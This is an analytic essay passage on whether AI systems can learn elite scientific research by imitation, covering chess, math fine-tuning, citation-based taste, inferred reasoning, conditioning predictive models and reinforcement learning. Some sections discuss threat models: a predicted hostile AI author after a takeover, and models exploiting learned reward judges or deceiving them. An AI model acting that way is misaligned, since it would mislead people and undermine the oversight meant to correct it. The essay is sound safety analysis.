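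An AI research assistant would face both difficulties. It might recover from mistakes more easily, because a scientist has time to check a calculation and can write down the reasons. StarCraft also tests speed and coordination, so a rating of 3,699 only loosely indicates how well imitation transfers judgement.

### Chess models that outplay the people they copied

An imitator can outperform its demonstrators. In a well-known example, *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to predict the next move in human chess games from an online server. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another on games by players up to 1,300, and a third on games by players up to 1,500. The first two reached a rating of about 1,500. For the first model, that is about 500 points above the limit for its training games, which is the gap between a casual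 player and a decent club player.

The improvement depends on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its most probable output. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as it predicts that move. Suppose that in some position every player finds the right move half the time and otherwise blunders, each in a different way. The model gives 50% to the right move and spreads the rest over many blunders. It therefore blunders half the time at temperature 1, but near temperature 0 it always plays the most likely move, which is the right one.

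Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a model at temperature 1 can't beat the best of the players it learned from. A low temperature can make this possible because it lets the players, in effect, vote on each move. Most of the benefit came from a few positions in each game where a player would otherwise have made a serious mistake.

The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not get past 1,500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 is rather like one rated 1,500 who makes random errors, but that the same isn't true of a 1,500 player compared with a 2,000 player. The 1,500 player's mistakes come from gaps in knowledge that other players of the same strength share. The data fit this explanation, since the moves in the higher-rated games were less varied. Zhang and colleagues say clearly that their result is about removing errors, and that they have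 no evidence of new abstract reasoning.

This helps in building a careful, competent researcher out of ordinary text. A model that never made an algebra mistake or forgot a control experiment would be better than most of the people it learned from. The same effect doesn't help much with errors that those people share. In 1912, for example, a vote among physicists would not have corrected Einstein's assumption about weak static fields.

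Voting can even be harmful when the goal is to imitate the elite. Suppose that one physicist in a thousand would see the promising approach to a problem and 600 would choose the same standard one. At temperature 1, the model tries the promising approach once in a thousand attempts. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the ratio between the two, so the standard approach becomes 360,000 times as likely as the promising one, instead of 600 times. A developer could first condition the model on elite researchers and let only them vote. But this requires enough of them to have faced similar situations. Chess players meet the same openings thousands of times, but hardly anyone has had to find the equations of gravity.

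### What a thousand worked solutions can do

The strongest evidence that small amounts of excellent text are enough comes from two studies of mathematical reasoning. *LIMO* (Ye and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters on 817 problems with carefully chosen worked solutions. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a hard competition for American school students, rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) similarly fine-tuned the same model on 1,000 problems and raised its score from 27% to 50%, or to 57% when the model was made to think for longer before answering. These scores measure ability, since a program can check the answers and the style of a solution doesn't count.

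*s1* selected its 1,000 training examples from a pool of 59,000 for difficulty, variety and quality. Training on them gave a score of 50% on the AIME, compared with 53% for the full pool and 37% for a random thousand. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the selected examples did one problem worse than the full pool and four better than the random thousand. The choice of examples probably matters, but the exact figures are unreliable.

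Both sets were rich in process text. The average solution in the *s1* set has several thousand tokens of working, including false starts and checks, and the whole set has less than 5 million tokens. That is within the range estimated for all the process text in the papers of 545 science laureates. If a set of that size could do for research what *s1* did for competition mathematics, the scarcity argument would be much weaker.

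Researchers disagree about what the examples did. Ye and colleagues think the model had already learned the mathematics in pretraining, and the examples only showed it how to use it. When they fine-tuned an older Alibaba model of the same size on the same examples, it scored about 10%. The older model had been trained on much less mathematics, so it had less to use. The *s1* result also supports this view, since 58,000 further examples should have helped more if the model was still learning new mathematics from each one.

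*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds some support. It finds that, for the same amount of computation, training repeatedly on a small set of long worked solutions can work better than training on a larger set. This would make sense if the model mainly needed to become thoroughly used to a way of working rather than to learn new facts.

The examples may still have taught the model something. A student who can't do algebra will get very little from a calculus lecture, but a student who can may learn calculus from it. A better test would be to let the original model attempt each problem hundreds of times. If it sometimes solves the problems that the fine-tuned model solves reliably, the fine-tuning has made an existing ability dependable. If it never does, the examples must have added something.

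School competitions are unusually well documented, with decades of problems and solutions online. If a thousand examples work by drawing out skills the model learned in pretraining, they will work for research only where pretraining taught the necessary skill, which is doubtful for choosing a problem or abandoning an approach. The model might still have learned parts of these skills from programmers' notes, Polymath comments and textbooks, and a small set of elite examples could then show it how to combine them.

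A version of Google's Gemini wrote the solutions in the *s1* set, and other AI models wrote many of those in *LIMO*. These systems had very probably learned to reason partly by reinforcement learning, so the models trained on their solutions were copying machines at least as much as people. Nobody has yet reported a similar improvement from a thousand examples of how elite scientists work, mainly because nobody has such a collection.

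### Learning taste from citations

A model might get around the shortage of examples by learning to compare research ideas rather than to write like the researchers who have them. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used 2.1 million arXiv papers to form 720,341 pairs, each made up of two papers from the same field and time, one with far more citations than the other. The model was given the title and abstract of each paper and had to pick the one with more citations. They trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer, so it is not strictly an imitator.

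This design has the advantage of also using ordinary papers. A rare kind of text has almost no effect on what the model learns from the mixture, but successful papers are never rare in a set of pairs, because each one appears beside a less successful one. Training can then focus entirely on how the two abstracts differ, rather than on what they share, such as grammar and notation.

On 1,000 new pairs of papers, the trained model with 30 billion parameters was right 82.7% of the time, compared with 69.7% before training. An answer counted only if the model gave the same one when the order of the papers was swapped. The model did equally well on papers from 2025, which came out after its training data ended. It also predicted which of two conference submissions would get higher scores from reviewers, with 88.5% accuracy. The improvement persisted in pairs linked to the same computer scientist,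 so the model must have been doing more than recognising famous laboratories.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% on the same 1,000 pairs without any of this training. The 1.1-point gap is about what chance would produce in a test of that size. Either GPT-5.4 had learned what makes a paper popular from pretraining, or it had memorized some of the papers.

This experiment measured judgement of what other scientists find useful, as shown by citations, and they may find a paper useful because it offers a convenient method or belongs to a crowded field. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers get few citations at first but become influential much later. Those papers are mislabelled, and they may well include some of the most original work. Most of the pairs also separate good papers from ordinary ones. The difference between a good paper and one that reshapes its field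 may be of another kind, and there are too few examples of it to affect the training much.

An abstract also describes work that has already succeeded, so the model never had to judge whether an experiment was worth doing before anyone had done it. Tong and colleagues tried to address this by training a second model to propose ideas that the first would rate highly. Three other language models preferred its ideas to those of the untrained version about 80% of the time. Nobody has carried out any of the ideas, so the second model may be proposing better research, or it may only have learned to imitate the style of highly cited abstracts.

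### One researcher's taste

Citations reflect the average taste of a whole community, but an imitator of an elite researcher needs to learn that person's taste. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to choose between pairs of research proposals. Their system started from a general model of which proposals turn out well, adjusted it to each researcher using 15 of that researcher's choices, and was then tested on predicting ten more.

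The adjusted system scored 0.693, where 1 means getting every choice right, and the general model alone scored 0.680. The difference amounts to about one of the test's 70 choices, so the experiment detected almost no benefit from the personal data. When Fan and colleagues repeated the test with a smaller language model, the score rose from 0.538 to 0.613 over the 15 choices, but it fluctuated and had been higher after 13.

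The researchers had different tastes, since two of them made opposite choices on the same pairs, but fifteen choices were too few to show how their tastes differed. Putting those choices in the prompt of a strong language model gave a score of 0.479, well below that of the general model, which had no information about the individual.

Choosing between two proposals takes a few minutes, so a willing researcher could supply hundreds of choices. These would record the researcher's judgement before the outcome was known, but not how the proposals were conceived, since somebody else has to think of both options first.

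## Going beyond the record: inferred reasoning, extrapolation and reinforcement learning

If nobody recorded how a researcher came up with an idea, a developer can still try to do without the record. A model might infer the reasoning from the finished paper, write the papers the researcher would have written with another twenty years to work, or learn to do research by trial and error. In each case a machine generates text that no person wrote. This somewhat weakens the safety argument for imitation, which relies on training data that show how people behave.

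### Inferring the thinking behind a finished text

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat ordinary text as a compressed version of the thinking behind it. When people read a research paper, they fill in the missing steps, and they learn more from the paper because of it. The researchers trained a language model to do something similar:

1. Cut each document into passages of about eight sentences.
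2. For each passage, have a model write the background knowledge and reasoning that could have led to it, given the three passages before.
3. Put the inferred reasoning before the passage half the time and after it the other half, and train a model to predict the whole sequence.
4. Let the newly trained model infer the reasoning again, and repeat the training.

The model learns to think and then write if the reasoning comes before the passage, and to infer the thinking from the writing if the reasoning comes after.

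In one training document, the writer told readers to centre their data before looking for the directions in which it varies most, but hardly explained why. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which inferred the reasoning in the first experiment, added that an uncentred average distorts the variance measured along each direction. Most of the inferred reasoning shown in the paper similarly explains a step that the writer skipped, as a competent teacher would.

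The first experiment used a small model, with 1.1 billion parameters, and a dataset of 480 million tokens of mathematical web pages. Every version trained on 8 billion tokens in total, so most went through the same text many times. The scores are for MATH, a set of competition problems, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The 480 million tokens, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
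| 8 billion different tokens of the same kind | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases with reasoning steps written into them | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| The 480 million tokens with inferred reasoning | 25.4% | 33.6% |

The inferred reasoning helped the small model more than having 17 times as much original text. But GPT-4o-mini is much better at math than the small model, so some of the improvement must come from GPT-4o-mini's knowledge. The paraphrases are the fairer comparison because GPT-4o-mini wrote them too, and the gain over them on MATH is 6 points.

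Ruan and colleagues then reduced the role of the stronger model. GPT-4o-mini supplied reasoning for only 240 million tokens, to get the small model started, and the small model did the rest itself on another 1.92 billion. For every passage it wrote four candidate pieces of reasoning, and the training program chose one of them at random in proportion to a weight:

weight = probability of the reasoning and the passage together ÷ probability of proposing that reasoning after seeing the passage

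Suppose that the model gives one candidate a probability of 1 in 1,000 before it has seen the passage, and gives the passage a 40% chance of following from that candidate. Their joint probability is 0.0004. Dividing this by 0.002, the probability that the model proposes the candidate after reading the passage, gives a weight of 0.2. Suppose a second candidate has a prior probability of 1 in 2,000, leads to the passage 60% of the time, and is proposed with probability 0.0005. Its weight is 0.6, so the program picks it three times as often. For whole paragraphs the probabilities are far smaller, but the arithmetic is the same. The weights are higher for reasoning that is simple and makes the passage likely, and lower for reasoning that the model proposes too readily.

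Scores on MATH rose for three rounds, or four when the team fine-tuned each model on similar problems before testing it. The models also did better than one trained for the same amount on the original text alone. Drawing more candidates per passage helped, up to eight, the most the team tried. Scores on GSM8K fell from round to round unless the team fine-tuned the models first. Ruan and colleagues suspect that training on so much mathematical text had damaged the model's grasp of ordinary language.

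### Whose reasoning it is

This procedure doesn't compare the inferred reasoning with what the author thought. With enough candidates, the weights favor the reasoning that is most probable under the model, given the passage. Ruan and colleagues call the inferred thoughts "plausible", which seems the right word.

Suppose a mathematician tried four approaches before the one in her paper. If the paper would read the same whichever four she had tried, no method can recover them from it. The model can only fill in four that a typical mathematician would have tried. This seriously limits how well it can imitate her, because her choice of approaches might be where she differs from a typical mathematician.

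The reasoning behind Einstein's 1913 paper would be hard to infer from the paper alone. A model could generate many sensible reasons for his claim that generally covariant equations were impossible to find, but they would probably not include the false belief about static fields that appears in his notebook. Even if they did, little in the paper would confirm that this was his reason.

The weights protect against one kind of hindsight because they include the probability of the reasoning before the model has seen the passage. This penalises a thought that makes sense only to someone who already knows the answer. But an exceptional researcher's best thoughts are also improbable beforehand, so the weights penalise them too. Such a thought can still get a high weight if it leads to a passage that hardly any ordinary line of thought would produce. The method should therefore recover some of what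 is unusual about a great researcher, but mainly where the published text is unusual.

A model may need only a plausible route to become capable. Students learn to prove theorems by routes the discoverers never took. But a model trained only on successful routes has no examples of an expert noticing that an idea is failing, and it may learn to proceed as if its first idea will work. Ruan and colleagues say that their method is still "myopic" because it explains one short passage at a time, and that it may not capture the planning behind something as long as a research paper. They tested it only on mathematical text, with small models.

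Nobody seems to have checked inferred reasoning against a researcher's real notes. The benchmark scores show that the reasoning helps solve problems, but they don't show whether it matches the author's own. A proper check would need notes that were not in the model's training data, which rules out the Polymath comments because they have been online since 2009.

The safety argument holds up fairly well here. People wrote all the passages, so the model still has to account for how people write. The gap is that nobody demonstrated the thoughts. If GPT-4o-mini wrote them, the model is imitating another AI system's version of human thinking. If the model wrote them itself, they only had to make human text likely, and reasoning that no person would follow can do that. Krueger's worry about a planner without human limits is harder to dismiss for the thoughts than for the text, because Cohen and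 Hutter's answer depends on data that such a planner would fail to predict. But the thoughts are in English, so a developer can read them and throw out the strange ones.

### Why prediction can demand more than writing did

A model might also infer the reasoning without any special procedure. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, argued that predicting a text can require more intelligence than writing it.

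His simplest example is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The list's author can choose 43 and 47, multiply them, and write down 2021, 43, 47. A model that predicts the text from left to right is given 2021 first and has to factorise it to predict the primes. With primes of several hundred digits, the author's task is still easy, but no known method would let the model factorise the product in a reasonable time.

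A physicist who reports in a paper's results section that an effect disappears below 40 kelvin has read that off an instrument. A model can predict the word "disappears" reliably only if it understands the physics or has seen the result before. Yudkowsky also points out that people spend hours or days composing passages that a model must predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each. He concludes that the training objective doesn't limit a model to the intelligence of the people who wrote its training data.

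If this is right, a model can learn more from text that reports results than it seems. A model trained hard enough to predict findings would have to learn something about how nature produces them, whether or not anyone wrote down how the scientist discovered them.

The pressure is weak for elite research, though, because the training text contains so little of it, and a model can often predict a famous result more easily by memorising it from textbooks. One reply to the essay objected more generally that knowing what a training objective rewards in the limit is little help in predicting what a model of limited size will learn. For example, evolution might reward someone for predicting lottery numbers, but nobody has acquired the ability.

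In a reply to Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano agreed that such a model would think in ways very unlike people and would become much smarter than a person in the limit. He thought the training objective left open whether the model does its most useful thinking to work out what a person would say, or does that thinking through the predicted words themselves. In the second case, the model is useful because it follows human steps of reasoning. He expected AI to transform the world well before it got near the limit, so he regarded this as a question to answer by experiment.

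Even a predictor with superhuman understanding would normally write like the person it is predicting. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who knows which mistakes her character makes and performs them. To use the predictor's extra understanding, a developer has to ask for something the person never wrote. One way is to describe an experiment that nobody has done and have the model write the results section. Real results depend partly on how the world works, so a good prediction of them could be better than the scientist's own guess. The safety argument concerns what an imitator does, and it seems to hold for this use. But its assumptions about what happens inside the model become harder to believe, because the process that produces the imitation is now more capable than any of the people imitated.

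### Asking for research from the future

A more ambitious request is for research that would take people decades. The alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth online) examined this in 2022, with a prompt asking for one of his own posts from 2050. He called the general idea the best of the "Dumb Alignment Ideas". Simulated alignment researchers should do no worse than the real ones would have, and could work faster.

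His main objection is that predicting research differs from simulating researchers. A simulation would put them somewhere quiet and let them work for decades. A prompted model instead predicts what text is likely to exist in 2050, which depends on what it predicts will happen before then. If it predicts that a hostile AI will have taken over by 2050, the most likely author of a post under Wentworth's name is that AI, writing to influence its readers. Nobody knows how wide the range is between a model that generalises too little and repeats what Wentworth has already published, and one that generalises too well and may produce the AI's work instead.

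Hubinger and colleagues (2023) discuss this danger at much greater length in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. It doesn't require a date in the prompt, because a request for outstanding work can also make an AI author more likely. The calculation is Bayes' rule again:

odds of an AI author = odds before reading the prompt × (share of AI papers this good ÷ share of human papers this good)

Suppose the model estimates that AI systems write 1% of the papers in the period it is predicting, and that one in 20 of the AI-written papers is as good as the prompt specifies.

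| Human papers as good as the prompt demands | Chance that an AI wrote the paper |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83% |
| 1 in a million | 99.8% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. The further the requested work goes beyond what people have done, the lower the probability a good predictor should give to a human author. Hubinger and colleagues still consider careful prompting of predictive language models the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from them, but they don't extend that recommendation to work far better than anything on record.

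In 2022, AI systems did not yet do original research, so a model would have had to extrapolate to predict what one would write. Training data now include research written by AI systems, so a model asked to continue a brilliant proof could reasonably infer that its author was an AI. Such an author need not be hostile, but a model that predicts an AI author is no longer imitating a person, so the argument that people don't destroy the world doesn't apply to what it will write.

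### How much improvement mimicry can buy

Wentworth also made a more general argument in terms of bits. Each bit of improvement doubles a chance, for example from 1 in 4 to 1 in 2. If a model's estimate of humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI is 1 in 32, people need 5 bits of help. If the estimate is about 1 in a million, they need 20.

Wentworth thinks mimicry can safely supply only a few bits. Suppose a developer altered the model's internals to make it predict a world without an AI takeover, which a prompt can't do. If the model had given a takeover a probability near 100%, the remaining futures would be strange ones, in which an asteroid or a nuclear war might have ended research. Hardly any would contain alignment researchers working in peace until 2050, so the developer would have to specify the world in much more detail. He also treats the number of bits as a measure of how far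 the model has to go beyond its training data, where it becomes less reliable.

A commenter disagreed with that last step, pointing out that an unlikely world need not be hard to predict. If each day is equally likely to be wet or dry, the weather over 30 days could follow any of about a billion patterns. A prompt that specifies one of them describes a 30-bit coincidence, but the model can easily continue from it. The right weather on election days could even get politicians elected who regulate AI very strictly, which would make a takeover less likely in the world the model is predicting. But the commenter admitted that the pattern might lead the model to give more weight to the possibility that an AI was controlling the weather.

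This is a good reply to the claim that bits measure difficulty, but it helps less with research, because assuming convenient weather doesn't make a model better at alignment theory. The developer has only placed the author in a safer world, and still needs the model to produce a good idea that isn't in the record.

Another reply comes closer to solving the problem. The developer has the model imitate one day of a researcher's work, over and over, instead of asking it about 2050. On each simulated day, the researcher wakes up at roughly the present date with no memory of the earlier days, but with a written record of everything they produced on those days. A thousand days would amount to four years of work without the model having to predict the future. The developer could also occasionally ask the real researcher a question to check that the imitation was still accurate.

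The proposal is related to iterated distillation and amplification, in which a developer has many copies of an imitator work together on a problem, trains a new imitator to match the group's output, and then repeats the process with the new one. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an analysis from the research organisation FAR AI, considers the imitation-based version less sensitive than other methods to AI systems exploiting one another's weaknesses.

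The repeated day keeps more of the safety argument than the prompt for 2050, because at every step the model does what a particular living person would do next. Its weak point is that no real researcher has ever worked like this. After a few hundred days, the researcher's notes would contain ideas she had never seen, and the model would have to guess how she would react to them. The model also needs to know how she gets from one day's notes to the next day's work, which published papers mostly leave out.

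### Letting the model make its own mistakes

Reinforcement learning doesn't require a record of anyone's failures, because the model produces failures of its own. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and makes 10,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each, a checking program will find about ten correct solutions. Training makes the model more likely to write whatever distinguishes those ten from the rest, so the next round of attempts should succeed more often. The attempts come to 100 million tokens of process text for a single problem, more than twice as much as all the transcribed papers of Leibniz, Newton, Darwin and Faraday combined.

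These tokens are much less useful per word than a great scientist's notes, but the model can make an unlimited number of them. Every attempt also comes with a reliable verdict, which the attempts in the Zurich notebook lack.

Reinforcement learning requires a model that already succeeds occasionally, since failures alone contain no correct solution to reinforce. Pretraining on human text usually brings the model to this level. The method also requires a way to tell successes from failures that takes little effort and doesn't accept failures that look like successes.

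Success is easy to recognise in mathematics because Lean can check a proof completely. DeepMind's AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean and learns by reinforcement learning from those that pass the check. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, including the year's hardest problem, which only five contestants had solved.

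AlphaProof started from a pretrained language model, so it still relied partly on human text. But it didn't need records of mathematicians' failed attempts, because it could generate its own. People still had to translate the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, since Lean can check a proof but not whether the formal statement matches the original problem. People had also chosen and solved each problem beforehand, so AlphaProof didn't have to work out which questions were worth asking.

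Open-ended research rarely offers such a complete check. In a machine-learning project, a program can test whether the code runs, but it can't easily test whether the experiment answers the question the researcher cares about.

### What a program can check

The useful boundary is between parts of research, since most projects contain some work that a program can check and some that it can't.

| Part of the research | Who or what can check it | How soon |
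|---|---|---|
| A formal proof is valid | A program | Seconds to hours |
| A piece of code passes its tests | A program | Seconds to hours |
| A chemical reaction gives the predicted product | A laboratory | Days to months |
| A new concept is useful | Other researchers | Years |
| The question was worth asking | Other researchers, who may disagree | Years or decades |
| A safety argument holds for a much more capable AI | Possibly nobody, before the AI exists | Perhaps too late |

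Reinforcement learning works best in the first two rows. The skill that distinguishes the best researchers seems to be mostly in the fourth and fifth, and much alignment research is in the last. Reinforcement learning therefore makes up for missing process text where people can already tell good work from bad, but helps least with the judgement that an imitator of elite researchers is supposed to supply.

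A developer could try to extend it by training one model to judge research and another to produce research that the first rates highly. Tong and colleagues did this with citations. But the second model gets the same reward for a good idea as for one that only looks good to the first. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* compares this arrangement with plain imitation. It rates the main system's ability to exploit the helper model that trains it as medium in both cases. With a learned reward, it rates the incentive to do so as strong and the overall risk as high, while for imitation it rates the incentive as low and the risk as low to medium.

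Imitation training doesn't reward a system for deceiving anyone, and the worst comparable failure is overfitting, which is fairly harmless. The FAR AI analysis ranks imitation among the methods least likely to fail through adversarial behaviour like deception, but adds that "Unfortunately, it also maxes out at around human performance." Reinforcement learning escapes that limit but loses the safety of imitation, because training favours any method that scores well, including methods no decent person would use.

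Developers usually keep part of the imitator by adding a penalty:

score = reward − *β* × log(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the imitator)

Here *β* sets the strength of the penalty. If the new model always follows a plan that the imitator would follow one time in a million, the logarithm is 13.8, and the penalty is 13.8*β*. The penalty is the same whether the plan lasts a minute or a year, so the reward from a long project could easily outweigh it. In the paper that describes today's leading systems as agents of this kind, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues argue that the penalty becomes unreliable for very capable agents. An imitator that accurately reflects the uncertainty about what people would do in unfamiliar situations gives some probability to nearly everything, so the agent can find a harmful plan that the imitator doesn't rule out.

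For checkable research, the shortage of elite text probably matters much less than the scarcity argument implies, but the systems that overcome it can't be assumed to be as safe as imitators. A developer might reduce the risk by using reinforcement learning only for narrow work, such as proving a stated theorem, and leaving the choice of theorems to people or to an imitator. This would help, but the developer would still have the original problem of finding an imitator that chooses well.

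### Whether an imitator can go on learning

Researchers also change as they work. A mathematician who spends two years on a problem develops concepts that she didn't have at the start, and she uses them to form others. Most current language models have parameters that stay fixed while the model is in use. A model can read new text in its prompt, but this doesn't permanently change it. Continual learning means continuing to update the parameters during use.

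In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argues that a model can't learn by imitation how to keep learning. He asks the reader to imagine a model that watches another program learn an Atari game over a million rounds of practice. The program improves by repeatedly changing its parameters, but the trained imitator has to reproduce all those changes while its own parameters stay fixed. Byrnes thinks that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, but that no practical one could. He expects a language model to be good at imitating a person as they are today, and also as they would be after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics. But he doesn't expect it to imitate the person's learning process well enough to reach a field that nobody has invented yet.

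Byrnes's best illustration is a thought experiment in which a language model is trained on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then given a linear algebra textbook in its prompt. He predicts that the model could not build on the subject. Each concept depends on others that the model has never learned, and it would have to make sense of all of them afresh every time it produced a token. A person new to linear algebra would need weeks to work through the book, but would then find it easy to read.

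A commenter took Byrnes to mean that imitation fails when people leave no trace of their learning, and Byrnes replied that his claim was stronger. He thinks the model would do no better if someone digitised the notes Arthur Cayley made while inventing matrices and added them to the prompt. On this view, even a complete record of elite research would not be enough for a model that can't change as it reads.

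The commenter wasn't persuaded, arguing that language models can write notes to themselves and that a model could learn to explain a new concept in terms it can easily pick up again later. Byrnes replied that such notes are just more textbook material. Neither has experimental evidence, though the linear algebra test would be expensive but possible to run.

There is a little evidence from small tasks, and readers of the post argued about what it shows. One cited *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, which trained a model to imitate another program's learning history and reported that the model improved faster than the program had. Byrnes objected that the model may simply have seen the better play from later in the history. He suggested cutting off the history before the program had finished improving, to see whether the model kept improving by itself. The reader conceded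 that the graph in question didn't settle this.

Byrnes had already argued about the consequences for safety with the AI researcher Cole Wyeth. Wyeth's proposal for making AI safer relied on Cohen and Hutter's claim that imitators are probably safe. Byrnes thought Wyeth faced a dilemma. A pure imitator captures a person at one moment and loses the ability to work things out over months, which is what makes a researcher valuable. If a developer adds continual learning to restore that ability, the result is only partly an imitator, and the added learning may change its goals.

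He gave the example of a program that learns Pac-Man by imitating people who are always kind to the ghosts. If it then learns from its score, it will soon stop being kind to them, however well it imitated people at first.

Wyeth answered that he wanted a system trained only to imitate, not a mixture, but with better algorithms that stay faithful for longer. People learn, so a good enough imitation of a person should learn too, and in the same way. He agreed that present imitators are not faithful enough, that developers would need a very good continual learning algorithm before they could build the imitator he wanted, and that the algorithms they find may not suit pure imitation. But he argued that if nobody finds a way for AI systems to cope with unfamiliar situations, the most dangerous systems won't exist either, and he saw no reason why imitators should lag far behind.

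Byrnes rejected that last step. If no one had ever played the board game Go, a program would have no games to imitate, but DeepMind's AlphaZero could still learn by playing against itself. Systems trained by imitation could therefore remain limited while other systems became powerful.

To make the disagreement precise, he proposed a test. An ordinary language-model network would be trained on a record of AlphaZero improving at chess from a beginner to a rating of 2,500, which is grandmaster level. Its parameters would then be fixed, to see whether it could continue the improvement to 3,500, far above any human player. Byrnes was sure that it could not. Wyeth agreed, but thought that a future imitator might manage it if it could play about as many practice games as AlphaZero had. Byrnes saw no good reason to expect this of imitation, and thought that a system that learns like AlphaZero would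 have to be built like AlphaZero.

Later in the exchange, Byrnes accepted Wyeth's assumptions for the sake of argument. If developers could find an algorithm that learns as Joe does, he asked, why not run a million copies of Joe at 100 times human speed and have them solve AI safety? Wyeth replied that it may be hard to faithfully imitate someone for a thousand years, because nobody has lived that long and there may be no right answer about what Joe would be like by then. Many short imitations in parallel would be easier to trust but less capable.

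Byrnes is right about the systems that developers are most likely to build. If training selects parameter changes by their score on a task, the safety argument stops applying from the first change, even if the system behaves well for a long time. A model that trains on its own notes is a less clear case. It is still learning to predict text, but a growing share of that text is its own, and small departures from human behaviour could build up.

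Wyeth's version would keep the safety argument, because each change would have to match what a person would have learned from the same experience. Training such a system would require a different kind of example from those in a paper or even a notebook. The examples would have to show what a researcher understood at many points over several years, what she read and tried in between, and how each of those things changed what she did next.

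## Recording research as it happens, and whether the records help

Only a living scientist can supply examples like these, and she could start now by letting somebody record her work. Suppose a recorder captures 10,000 words on each of 250 working days, from her notes, her messages and what she says in meetings. An hour of discussion a day would produce nearly that many. A year of recording would come to 2.5 million words, or about 3.3 million tokens, which is more than the 2.6 million tokens in an average chemistry laureate's lifetime of papers.

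A hundred researchers who did this for five years would leave 1.65 billion tokens, more than the papers of all 545 science laureates combined. Much of it would be small talk and administration. Even if only a tenth were about the research, each person would leave 330,000 tokens of process text a year, at least two and a half times as much as a chemistry laureate's published papers contain.

Recording could provide enough text from any living researcher who agrees to it, but it does less to fix the shortage of important decisions, because researchers make few of them. A researcher who makes five small choices each working day, such as which test to run next, makes about 1,250 a year, and a model could learn a lot from those. But she may choose a new problem only twice a year, so ten years of recording would contain 20 examples of choosing a problem, which seems to be the skill that matters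 most.

Recording also does less damage to the safety argument than inferred reasoning or reinforcement learning, because the examples still come from people.

### Who is recording what

The largest scheme was proposed in August 2025 in *Teaching AI How Science Actually Works*, an essay by Ben Reinhardt for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Reinhardt gives the example of making carbon nanotubes. A paper might tell readers to heat a carbon source to 800°C with a nickel catalyst, but it won't mention that the reactor needs three hours to reach an even temperature, or that residue from the previous run affects the yield.

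Reinhardt wants new laboratories where software logs every keystroke and every instruction to a machine, and scientists wear body cameras. The laboratories would train AI models on the recordings and use the models in their own research, because he thinks nobody can tell beforehand which data will be useful.

The programme would cost $2 billion over eight years. Twenty pilot laboratories would each get $10 million in total for the first two years, and five of them would then share $900 million in each of two three-year phases. The essay gives both $50 million and $60 million as the yearly budget for each of the five, but only the higher figure fits the total. If each of the five employed 100 researchers, and each researcher produced 10,000 words a day, they would record about 10 billion tokens in six years. Reinhardt suggests that research in the chosen fields could become 10 to 100 times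 as productive, but he doesn't explain how he got these figures.

Cameras would capture a lot that notes leave out, though not everything. Bisht and colleagues point out that an experienced researcher can recognise a curve with the wrong shape without being able to fully explain how. A video would show what she looked at and what she did next, but a model would have to infer what she had noticed.

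A group at the University of Minnesota is already recruiting scientists on a much smaller scale. Minnesota NLP's *How does real science actually get done?* describes three open datasets. SciHarbor collects computing tasks with known correct outcomes to test AI agents, and doesn't record anyone at work. For Lab Workflows, scientists wear a head-mounted camera for two sessions of about an hour and explain aloud what they are doing. ResearchWorkflow records keystrokes, screen video, meeting notes and documents from a project for 6 to 12 months, and includes three one-hour interviews about the researchers' reasoning.

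ResearchWorkflow comes closest to the record of learning that Wyeth's imitator would need. But the group is mainly recruiting graduate students and other laboratory members, while professors help decide what counts as correct. It pays $150 to each person in the camera sessions, and $150 per team for every four months of a long project. The recordings will mostly show how students and ordinary scientists work. That is useful for building a competent assistant, but it does little to fix the shortage of examples from elite researchers.

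Liu and colleagues' tool uses the conversations that researchers already have with AI coding agents, so it doesn't need cameras. When a session ends, the agent reads back through it and sorts the important events into seven types, including decisions, experiments, dead ends and changes of direction. Decision entries list the alternatives and the evidence, and dead-end entries give the idea, how it failed and the lesson. Each entry also has a label showing where it came from, and an idea from the AI stays labeled as the AI's until the researcher explicitly confirms it.

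These labels would matter a lot to anyone training an imitator. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude, the company's own model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase that May. In a session of this kind, the researcher may type only "try it without the second filter" and leave the AI to write several pages. A model trained on the whole conversation would mostly learn to imitate another AI, and the safety argument would cover only the researcher's few lines.

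Alasdair Russell's genome-editing group at Cambridge has begun to log its discussions, according to the essay *AI needs science’s search history*. The group stores ideas as points in a graph that branches when a meeting produces two plausible experiments. The essay doesn't report any results from the log, and its publisher, Air Street Press, is an investor that may have an interest in the subject.

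AI agents are much easier to record than people. *OpenDiscoveryTrace*, a 2026 dataset, contains 558 complete records of agents working on scientific tasks, with their thoughts, errors and stated confidence at each step. The three strongest models had similar success rates, between 84% and 89%, but the records show that Claude Opus 4.6 made 2.5 errors per task and GPT-5.4 made only 0.08, a difference that the success rates alone would not have revealed.

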